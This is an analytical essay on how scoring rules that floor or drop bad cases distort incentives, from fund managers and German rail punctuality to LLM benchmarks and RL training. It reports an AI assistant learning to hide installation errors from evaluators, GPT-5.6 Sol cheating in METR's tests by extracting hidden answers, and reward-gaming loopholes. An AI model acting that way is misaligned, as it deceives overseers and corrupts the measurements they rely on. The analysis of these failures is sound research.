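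Innes and David Sappington, another early writer on limited liability, studied single-period contracts. In *A Continuous-Time Dynamic Contracting Problem with Limited Liability and Finite Horizon*, Bovo, De Angelis and Villeneuve (2026) let the manager adjust effort continuously until a fixed end date. Output grows with effort but fluctuates at random, and the manager dislikes risk. In an older model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, the best pay for such a manager is a fixed sum plus a constant share of output, so the manager would owe the owner money after a very bad run. Bovo and colleagues rule out a negative final payment.

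This condition affects the contract long before the end date. At each moment the contract has some remaining value to the manager, which falls after bad luck. If that value reaches zero, the final payment must also be zero, because a payment that can't be negative and averages zero must always be zero. The manager then stops working. To reduce this danger, the owner makes pay less sensitive to output early on, when there is plenty of time for bad luck, and raises the sensitivity to Holmström and Milgrom's level as the end approaches. The owner also promises more at the start than the manager could get elsewhere, which keeps the value further from zero. Bovo and colleagues call this premium the Golden Hello and show that longer contracts require a larger one. The size of the fluctuations is fixed in their model, so the manager can't gamble.

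### Fund managers who have fallen behind

Mutual fund managers often have a floor on their losses that isn't written into any contract. Fund companies usually charge a percentage of the money they manage. Investors tend to rush into the year's best funds and are slower to leave the worst ones, so an excellent year adds more to a company's income than a terrible year takes away. Economists compare this to a tournament. A manager who is well behind in June has little more to lose by December and may take more risk to catch up.

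Brown, Harlow and Starks tested this prediction in 1996 using data on 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. They measured each fund's volatility, the standard deviation of its returns, and found that funds with a poor first half-year then raised their volatility more than the leading funds. A year later, Chevalier and Ellison estimated how investors' money responds to performance and worked out which funds would gain from more risk. They compared funds' shareholdings in September and December and found that managers had changed the riskiness of their portfolios in the predicted direction.

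The half-year result depends on how one measures volatility. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the comparison with daily returns and found that the difference between losing and winning funds disappeared. Monthly data give very rough estimates. If returns are normally distributed, a standard deviation calculated from six monthly returns has a margin of error of about 32%, compared with about 6% for one calculated from 126 daily returns.

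Imprecise estimates alone would only blur a pattern, but Busse also found that the monthly figures were biased because a fund's return on one day is correlated with its return on the next. If this correlation is 0.1, the variance over a month of 21 trading days is about 19% higher than 21 times the daily variance, and volatility is about 9% higher. If the correlation changes from one half of the year to the other, the fund's risk can therefore appear to change even though the manager has done nothing.

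Busse's paper did not settle the dispute. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker later argued that such correlation distorts tests with daily data more than tests with monthly data. Taylor showed in a theoretical model that when managers anticipate each other's choices, the leading manager may be more likely to gamble than the trailing one, so a test only for gambling by losers could miss the effect of the incentive. Chevalier and Ellison's result is somewhat more reliable than the half-year comparison because they examined the funds' holdings. Fund managers have a clear reason to gamble when they are behind, but it is uncertain how many do.

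### Guessing when a wrong answer scores zero

Many tests of language models similarly limit how low a wrong answer can score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, persist partly because the usual tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A user would usually prefer no answer to a wrong one, so a wrong answer is worth less than zero, but the test records it as zero.

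Under all-or-nothing grading, a model that is 5% sure of somebody's birthday has an expected score of 0.05 points if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues state the general result that abstaining is never the best response for a test-taker who knows the grading is all or nothing, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The proof is that at least one answer has some chance of being right, while abstaining always scores zero.

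To see how common such grading is, they examined ten popular benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, admitting ignorance might score lower than giving a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

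*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all the questions and got more than three quarters of them wrong. The later GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

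They propose charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence above which the designer wants an answer. A correct answer still earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 version mistakenly gives 2 for t = 0.75.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure expects 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6. This is the investment firm's calculation from the start of the section, with a wrong answer in place of the loss. Examiners have long used such penalties for people. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point makes a blind guess worth exactly nothing.

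A designer can get the same result without negative scores by awarding 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. In both cases, abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer, and the gap determines how much guessing raises the expected score.

The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do, and a wrong weight limit for a lift can do more than a misread acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to include its scoring rule, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. They want this added to the main benchmarks instead of to separate hallucination tests, because a developer may ignore a good result on a minor test if achieving it lowers scores on all the major ones.

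In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The table gives accuracy and a net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Each cell shows the figure without the safeguard, then the figure with it.

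| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When GPT-5 was not told the rule, the safeguard cut its wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%. Its accuracy fell too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. Merely stating the penalty also raised every model's net score, which suggests the models respond to the stakes when they know them.

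Kalai and colleagues report that the safeguard helped at every penalty, including zero, when the rule was stated. The result at zero is less impressive because they used a different safeguard there, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

Some evaluations already count errors against a model. The *Nature* article mentions a recent net score that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, reports a hallucination rate beside its accuracy. The website Live in the Future quotes rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The same table gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, so the 86% can't be a share of all questions. Presumably, of the questions GPT-5.5 didn't get right, it answered 86% wrongly instead of abstaining. Accuracy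 is still the usual headline number in the field, however.

### Training with a penalty for overconfidence

A benchmark affects a model only through the people who develop it, but a training reward affects it directly. Developers commonly train models to reason by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, which has the same floor as the benchmarks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed that reward and measured the effect. Their model gives an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

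1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct, and −q² if it is wrong.

The squared terms are the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence lowers the reward by 0.81, and the same answer given with 10% confidence lowers it by 0.01. If the true chance of being correct is p, a model maximizes its expected reward by honestly reporting a confidence q equal to p. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Unlike Kalai and colleagues' penalty, this reward doesn't require the designer to choose a threshold.

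Other ways of scoring confidence can create a new loophole. A model rewarded only on its Brier score could get the highest reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it, because its forecast would be perfect. Adding a point for correct answers closes this loophole with the Brier score but not with the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong one with zero confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the method also works with other bounded scores that reward honest confidence, so limiting the penalty helps to prevent gaming here.

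They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap is 0.3.

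| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On mathematics problems, in a separate training run, the error was 0.10 instead of 0.26, again with nearly the same accuracy. The models trained with the new reward also wrote out an analysis of their uncertainty, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis, and its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the new model to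 leave the analysis out, its error was still just 0.09.

However, an average gap of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. The experiment also measured the model's stated confidence, not whether it declined to answer, so someone would have to choose the confidence level below which the model should withhold its answer.

Rewarding abstention directly carries a different risk, that the model will stop answering altogether. A model might be right on 40% of questions but unable to tell which. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining earns 0, answering everything earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 per question, so the model does better to abstain every time. Once it does, all its attempts earn the same reward, and training has no basis for improving its answers.

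### How much of hallucination scoring explains

Models make false statements before anyone has scored their answers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the words of a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid, on a test made up half of true statements and half of random errors. Using the model's own probabilities to make that decision, they prove that

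err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the model's error rate when it writes, err_iiv is its error rate on the validity test, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

If a person's birthday never appears in the text and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the model cannot tell the true date from the other 364. It therefore rejects all 365 and gets half of the validity test wrong. With δ equal to zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate when it names a date is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

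An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), derived a related bound for arbitrary facts like birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this framework has no separate notion of truth. It counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the body of documents from which the training text comes, so a true statement outside those documents would count as a hallucination.

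These bounds apply to pretrained models. Later training can teach a model to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. They argue that scoring is why developers haven't moved further toward abstention. In its summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI puts the claim modestly, writing that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but mostly encourage guessing. Scoring plausibly influences how models behave, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, designs and training methods, but neither version of the paper measures how large the effect is.

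The results of Damani and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the training reward contributes to overconfidence. On the six unfamiliar tests, training for correctness raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, so most of the error existed before that training. The new reward brought the error down to 0.21, so a better reward can remove much more overconfidence than the ordinary one created. However, a model's stated confidence may differ from the probabilities it assigns to its words. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart showing that, on multiple-choice questions, those probabilities were well calibrated for GPT-4 before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

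When the instructions for SimpleQA set the penalty for a wrong answer at 3 or 9, all four models abstained more often but still ended with negative scores, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Expecting no penalty therefore doesn't seem to fully explain their guessing. Either they overestimated what they knew, or training had left them with a habit of answering that the instructions could not overcome. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and if there is a habit, past scoring could have caused it.

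The hallucination rates quoted for AA-Omniscience, if accurate, also suggest that accuracy benchmarks leave developers a good deal of choice over how often their models hallucinate. The companies behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet one model's quoted rate is more than twice the other's.

Penalties also can't prevent an error that a model has no doubts about. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. A penalty might have made it abstain if it had recognised its uncertainty. The company's reasoning model R1 found the right answer, 1, by a better method, spelling the word out letter by letter.

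## Records that leave out the bad cases

Many statistics drop the bad cases and average the rest, unlike a test, which still counts a wrong answer that scores zero. The people judged by the average can often influence which cases remain. Suppose three of a railway's ten trains are late, so its punctuality is 70%. If it cancels those three, punctuality rises to 100% because all the trains that still run are on time, but the service has got worse. If the cancelled trains would have been 20 minutes late, and their passengers must now wait an hour for the next one, the average delay across the ten trainloads rises from 6 minutes to 18.

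Each cancellation raises the figure by more than the one before, from 70% to 77.8%, then to 87.5%, then to 100%. Running one late train on time would have raised it to 80%, so the first cancellation brings 7.8 of the 10 points that a real improvement would. On a large network, the gain from cancelling a late train is roughly the gain from running it on time multiplied by the current punctuality rate. Cancelling a late train therefore raises the figure almost as much as running it on time when punctuality is 95%, but only about 60% as much when punctuality is 60%. A researcher who runs several trials and reports only the best result is also selecting cases, but more extremely.

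### Punctuality on German railways

Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state-owned railway company, excludes trains that it cancels for all or part of their route from its punctuality figure. The company's public Q&A, *Fragen und Antworten zur Pünktlichkeit* (2019), defines punctuality as the share of stops that trains reach less than six minutes late. For example, a train from Hamburg to Berlin that is six minutes late at its only intermediate stop but punctual in Berlin scores 50%.

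Deutsche Bahn gave several reasons for leaving out cancelled trains. It said that Swiss and Austrian railways do the same, and that it is hard to say what punctuality to give a train that never arrives. But dropping a case from an average has the same effect as giving it the average value of the remaining cases, so a cancelled train is in effect counted as being as punctual as the average train that ran. The company also said that more than 99% of its 24,000 daily passenger trains ran, so including the cancelled ones would hardly change the result. It added that cancellations cost it money, because regional authorities pay less for the service and long-distance passengers can claim compensation.

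Cancellations of long-distance trains are now common enough to matter when measuring punctuality. According to Kölnische Rundschau's *Etwa jeder zwölfte Fernzug ganz oder teilweise ausgefallen*, 8% of these trains did not run for all or part of their route in the first half of 2026, three percentage points more than a year earlier. Punctuality among the trains that ran was 58.7%, but it would be about 54% if every cancelled or shortened train counted as late. This estimate is rough because the official statistic counts stops, and a shortened train still makes some of them.

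Deutsche Bahn acknowledges that it sometimes ends a very late train's journey early so that the return trip can start on time. Germans call this the "Pofalla-Wende", or Pofalla turn, after a former member of the company's board. In the Science Media Center briefing *Wie wird die Bahn wieder pünktlich* (2025), a transport researcher explained that if a train can't reach its turning point in time, the company must turn it early, cancel the next trip, or start that trip perhaps half an hour late. A paper from the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, lists early turning among the causes of regional cancellations.

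Turning a train around early can be good for passengers overall. If trains run every hour and one is an hour late, the next train is right behind it. The passengers who must get off lose only a few minutes, while those waiting for the return trip avoid a long delay. In the Bundestag's *Kundenbezogene Pünktlichkeitserfassung bei der Deutschen Bahn AG* (2019), the government told opposition members that it had no objection when the delay was about as long as the interval between trains and the next train would not be overcrowded. But if the train were only ten minutes late, turning it early would strand its passengers for most of an hour. The punctuality figure can rise in both cases, so it gives the company no reason to prefer the helpful turn to the harmful one.

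The magazine *Der Spiegel*, citing internal memoranda and staff chats, made the more serious allegation that Deutsche Bahn cancels trains to improve its punctuality statistics. Logan's *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats* describes two cases from September 2025. The company cancelled a late express at Cologne on the 11th and an express from Munich to Hamburg on the 16th. It attributed the second cancellation to a staff shortage, but *Der Spiegel* says the chats show that the purpose was better punctuality figures. Employees told the magazine that both trains continued to their destinations without passengers.

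Deutsche Bahn denied that it generally cancels usable trains to improve its figures, but did not dispute these two cancellations. It said they made sense because passengers had other connections and it had to protect other trains from delays. In a statement to NPR's *Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst* (2025), the company objected that the report relied on "chat messages between dispatchers" rather than the data behind the statistics. This doesn't fully answer the allegation, because the data could be accurate even if a dispatcher cancelled a train for the wrong reason. The empty trains don't settle the matter either, because an empty train can skip its stops and make up time, which would help the company's next service as well as its figures.

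osna.fm's *Train Punctuality* reports that the head of the train drivers' union called the practice an "open secret" among staff. That is another allegation, from a union that went on strike against the company in 2024. The documented facts are that the statistic leaves out cancelled trains, that the company turns some late trains early, and that it cancelled the two expresses. How often it cancels trains mainly to improve the figure is unknown.

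The company has a reason to care about the figure, which Deutsche Bahn's *Punctuality* calls the most important quality indicator for the group's rail operations. In March 2025 the company forecast that 65% to 70% of long-distance services would be punctual that year, but the result was 60.1%, down from 62.5% in 2024. The management board sets punctuality targets each year and the supervisory board confirms them, according to Deutsche Bahn's *Targets*. The chief executive, Evelyn Palla, set a target of at least 60% for 2026, according to cash.ch's *Deutsche Bahnchefin*.

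The company could have raised punctuality from 58.7% to that target by cancelling about 2.2 more late trains for every 100 that ran. This shows only how sensitive the figure is to cancellations. Punctuality fell while cancellations rose, and a Green member of parliament quoted by Kölnische Rundschau blamed both largely on faulty vehicles. Researchers could test the allegation by comparing how often equally late trains were cancelled when the company was close to its target and when it was not.

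Deutsche Bahn also has a passenger-based measure that accounts for cancelled trains and missed connections. It combines bookings with actual train movements, works out which alternative each stranded passenger could have taken, and counts a journey as punctual if the passenger arrives less than 15 minutes late. According to the Bundestag paper, 80.1% of journeys were punctual in 2018, compared with 74.9% of train stops. The passenger figure is higher because it allows a longer delay. Deutsche Bahn said that more than 90% of long-distance trains reached their destinations on time under nearly the same 15-minute limit, so the passenger figure was at least ten points lower than the comparable train figure. Missed connections account for part of this gap, so it can't all be attributed to cancellations.

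North Rhine-Westphalia reports cancellations of regional trains separately from punctuality, so mobil.nrw's *Faktenblatt Pünktlichkeit* leaves them out of the punctuality figure. A company could still raise its punctuality figure by cancelling a late train, but its cancellation record would get worse.

### Pupils outside the tested group

Schools have a similar incentive when a state rates them by their pupils' test scores but exempts some pupils, such as those in special education. A school can then raise its average by teaching better or by moving weak pupils into an exempt group. American economists have studied this using many pupil records, so the evidence is much better than it is for German trains.

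In *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (2002), David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler used records from six large Florida counties from before and after the state introduced a new test. They followed the same pupils over time, so lasting differences between pupils could not explain the results. After the test arrived, the probability that a school classified a pupil as disabled rose by a little over five percentage points. The increase was largest for poor pupils and those with low earlier scores, especially in schools that served many poor families and were more likely to get a bad rating. A general trend towards diagnosing more disabilities would explain an overall rise more easily than one concentrated where schools had the most to gain.

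In *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (2006), Julie Cullen and Randall Reback studied Texas, where a school's rating depended on the pass rate in each sufficiently large ethnic or income group, so a single group could lower the whole school's rating. Suppose a school needs a 70% pass rate, and 27 of the 40 pupils in one group (67.5%) would pass. Exempting two of the pupils who would fail raises the group's pass rate to 27 out of 38, or 71%. Exempting two pupils from a group at 40% or 90% would not improve the rating.

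Cullen and Reback therefore compared exemptions between groups in the same school, between schools, and between periods with different rules. The comparison within schools is useful because a new head teacher or a larger special-education budget would probably affect every group. Cullen and Reback found what they call a moderate degree of strategic behaviour.

Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) examines Chicago, which from 1996 put schools with low reading scores on probation and made some pupils repeat a year if they failed the city's tests. Jacob compared pupils' results with earlier trends in Chicago and with those in other large Midwestern cities. Maths and reading scores rose sharply, but teachers also placed more pupils in special education and made more pupils repeat a year before they reached the grades in which the tests decided promotion. Younger pupils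 did no better on a separate state exam that had no consequences for them. Jacob traced much of the gain to effort and to skills specific to the city's test, so excluding pupils was only one of several ways the scores could overstate what pupils had learned.

Schools exclude fewer pupils when doing so puts their funding at risk. In *Vouchers, Responses, and the Test-Taking Population* (2013), Rajashri Chakrabarti compared Florida schools that had narrowly received a failing grade with schools that had narrowly avoided one. The failing schools moved more pupils into an exempt category for those with limited English, but she found no similar increase in special education. By then Florida gave disabled pupils vouchers for private schools, so a school that classified a pupil as disabled risked losing the pupil and their funding. Chakrabarti suggests this risk discouraged schools from using the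 special-education category.

Some of the reclassified pupils may have needed special help for years, and the test may have made schools look more closely at them. The studies estimate how many more pupils schools exempted, but not how many of those exemptions were wrong.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

Human evaluators may also be unable to see the bad parts of an AI system's work. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses or actions and choose the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens if the people see only part of what the system did, such as when an assistant runs dozens of commands on a computer but the evaluator sees only a log.

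Let s be everything that happened in one attempt at a task, and G(s) its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only a record of s, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the attempt by its expected value under that belief. Lang and colleagues call this apparent value G_obs(s). They define two errors,

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs),

where E⁺ is how much the evaluator overestimates the attempt and E⁻ is how much he or she underestimates it. For a policy π, J(π) is the average true value and J_obs(π) is the average apparent value. With enough comparisons, ordinary training favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

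A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to another policy, if the evaluator overestimates it more on average (a higher E⁺) and it looks better (a higher J_obs). It shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates it less on average (a lower E⁻) but it actually performs worse (a lower J). It performs worse because it puts too much effort into making a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

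Their main theorem compares a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value with a second policy that is best by true value but not by apparent value. If the same events always produce the same record, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The proof uses the fact that J_obs − J equals the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻ for any policy. The first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have a higher average E⁺, a lower average E⁻ or both. A higher average E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower average E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

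In one example, an assistant has to install two pieces of graphics software, and the second installation may fail. The assistant can skip it, try it normally, or try it with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

Some invented values show how the evaluator's belief determines whether the assistant learns to hide errors. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it 0, a failure with a visible error −2, and a hidden failure −6, because the user will waste hours looking for the cause. If the installation succeeds half the time, trying normally is worth 2 on average and hiding errors is worth 0. But an evaluator who thinks a silent log means a hidden failure with probability p, and a skipped installation otherwise, values that log at −6p. Hiding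 errors is therefore rewarded more than showing them when −6p is greater than −2, which happens when p is below a third. An evaluator who puts the probability at 10% teaches the assistant to hide errors, while one who puts it at 50% does not. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on their own version of the example, and the agents changed their behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

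The evaluator's belief determines what the missing evidence is worth, as the average of the remaining trains did in the German statistic. Making evaluators more suspicious can backfire, as another of Lang and colleagues' examples shows. In it, the ordinary installation prints nothing when it succeeds and an error when it fails. The assistant can also skip the installation, which also prints nothing, or ask for a long log that proves success but wastes the evaluator's time.

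Suppose that a successful installation is worth 6, or 5 with the long log, that a failed one is worth −2, that skipping is worth 0, and that installation again succeeds half the time. The best choice is the ordinary installation, worth 2 on average. If the evaluator believes with probability q that silence means success, skipping appears to be worth 6q and the long log 1.5. The assistant therefore produces the long log when q is below 0.25 and skips the installation when q is above it. No value of q in this example makes the assistant choose the ordinary installation, because skipping earns the same credit for silence without the risk of a visible error.

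The problem would disappear if evaluators knew exactly what policy the system followed and reasoned perfectly about it. In the first example, they would raise p as the assistant began to hide more errors. Lang and colleagues call such evaluators unrealistic. They also tested a training method that accounts for the evaluator's limited view. It found the best action in three of four small simulated cases in which ordinary training failed, although they attribute one of those successes to luck.

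Even that method requires knowing what evaluators believe when they see each record, and sometimes that knowledge is not enough. In the graphics example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices can't reveal which they would prefer. The simulations also used artificial evaluators with known beliefs. Real evaluators are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad.

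### Discarded runs in a test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Anyone who measures an AI system also has to decide what to do with bad cases. The research organisation METR measures models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes. METR gives a model many tasks, fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

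In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

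The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these runs as failures, which is its usual rule, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

In a hypothetical set of ten runs on tasks that take 16 hours, a model succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. The three rules give success rates of 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the other tasks fit the same pattern, the time horizon is below 16 hours under the first rule, 16 hours under the second and longer under the third.

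Leaving out the four runs gives the right success rate only if, without cheating, the model would have succeeded in them as often as in the other six. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving those runs out removes attempts that would have failed, and the estimate is too high. If it cheats because cheating is quicker, even on tasks it could solve, the estimate may be too low. The success rate without cheating could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the four tasks the model could have solved.

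METR's discarded runs were also spread unevenly, and leaving them out left no data for several long tasks that would have been especially useful for the estimate. The upper part of the curve then depended on fewer long tasks and on the pattern among shorter ones, and a small change in the curve's slope can move the 50% point a long way. The 95% interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. When cheating counted as failure, the interval was 5 to 40 hours.

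METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors at software and research tasks. This judgement relies partly on information from OpenAI, which also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

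METR also thinks the wording of its tasks and prompts may affect how often a model cheats. If so, clearer instructions could change how many runs METR discards, and therefore the estimated time horizon, even if the model's ability stayed the same.

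## Language models trained with over-length answers left out

METR calculated its three estimates after the test was over, so they did not change GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning have to decide in advance how to treat missing results, and the model adapts to their choice. Missing results are common with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before giving a final answer. This working can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Long answers are slow and expensive to generate, so developers set a length limit, often about 8,000 tokens at first, and stop any answer that reaches it.

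An answer stopped at the length limit usually contains no final result to check. Developers can score it as wrong, which censors the signal, or mask it so it doesn't affect the training update, which truncates the signal. Machine-learning papers often call the answer itself "truncated" in both cases, so this section uses "cut answer" to avoid confusion.

### Grading answers against each other

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and a program checks the final results. An answer with reward r then receives the advantage

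A = (r − m)/s,

where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training makes the text of answers with positive advantages more likely and the text of answers with negative advantages less likely. Only comparisons within the group matter, so rewards of 1 and 0 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and −1.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, argue for masking cut-off answers because scoring them as wrong can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model scored 30% after ordinary GRPO and 36% when they masked cut-off answers, which also made training more stable. Four further changes brought the score to 50%. Masking was the first change they added,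 so the six-point gain is a fairly direct measure of its effect, though it comes from one model and one exam.

But masking also changes how a cut answer compares with a wrong one. The table shows three ways to treat a group of eight answers, of which three are right, three are wrong and two are cut.

| Treatment of cut answers | Right | Wrong | Cut | Finishing pays if the chance of being right is above |
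|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0% |
| Masked, but counted as zero in the group average | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 | 37.5% |
| Masked and left out of the group average | +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |

In the first row, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so wrong and cut answers both get −0.77. In the last row, only the six finished answers count, and the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. A wrong answer gets −1 and a cut answer gets 0, so running past the limit scores better than a wrong answer.

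The last column follows from the formula. Finishing an answer that has a chance p of being right gives an expected advantage of (p − m)/s. A masked answer has an advantage of zero, so finishing is better only when p is greater than m. When developers leave cut answers out of the average, m is the accuracy of the finished answers, so a cut answer is assigned the value of an average finished one, as with Deutsche Bahn's cancelled trains.

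Suppose the model is stuck on a problem near the length limit and has a 20% chance of being right if it stops and guesses. If answers cut off at the limit count as wrong, guessing has an expected advantage of −0.36, which is better than the −0.77 for running over. If the developers instead mask those answers and leave them out of the average, running over is better, because it has an advantage of zero and guessing has an expected advantage of −0.6.

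Wrong answers that finish within the limit indirectly encourage the model to run over. Training on them makes the model less likely to stop with a guess that usually fails, and therefore more likely to do something else at that point, such as writing past the limit. The zero for an over-length answer doesn't directly encourage this, because a masked answer has no effect on the update.

### Skywork's experiment with masking

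He, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI describe their trial of masking in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They began with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long solutions by imitating DeepSeek's R1. In the first stage of training, they set a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off about 40% of the answers at first.

If cut answers count as wrong, the accuracy that training tries to raise is the average, over all problems, of

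(chance of finishing) × (accuracy when finished).

The model can improve this product by finishing more often or by reasoning better. In the first 100 steps of training, it mostly learned to finish. Overall accuracy rose because the share of answers that were cut off dropped sharply. Accuracy on the finished answers fell at first and began to rise slightly only later.

The fall in accuracy on finished answers could have happened without the model reasoning any worse. If a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, its overall accuracy is 42%. If it learns to finish 90% and gets 60% of those right, its overall accuracy rises to 54%. The answers that used to run over the length limit were probably to harder problems, so finishing them would lower the accuracy on finished answers. Some answers may also have got worse because the model shortened its reasoning.

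He and colleagues wanted training to improve the model's reasoning rather than just shorten its answers, so they compared the three treatments in the table above, using groups of 16 answers.

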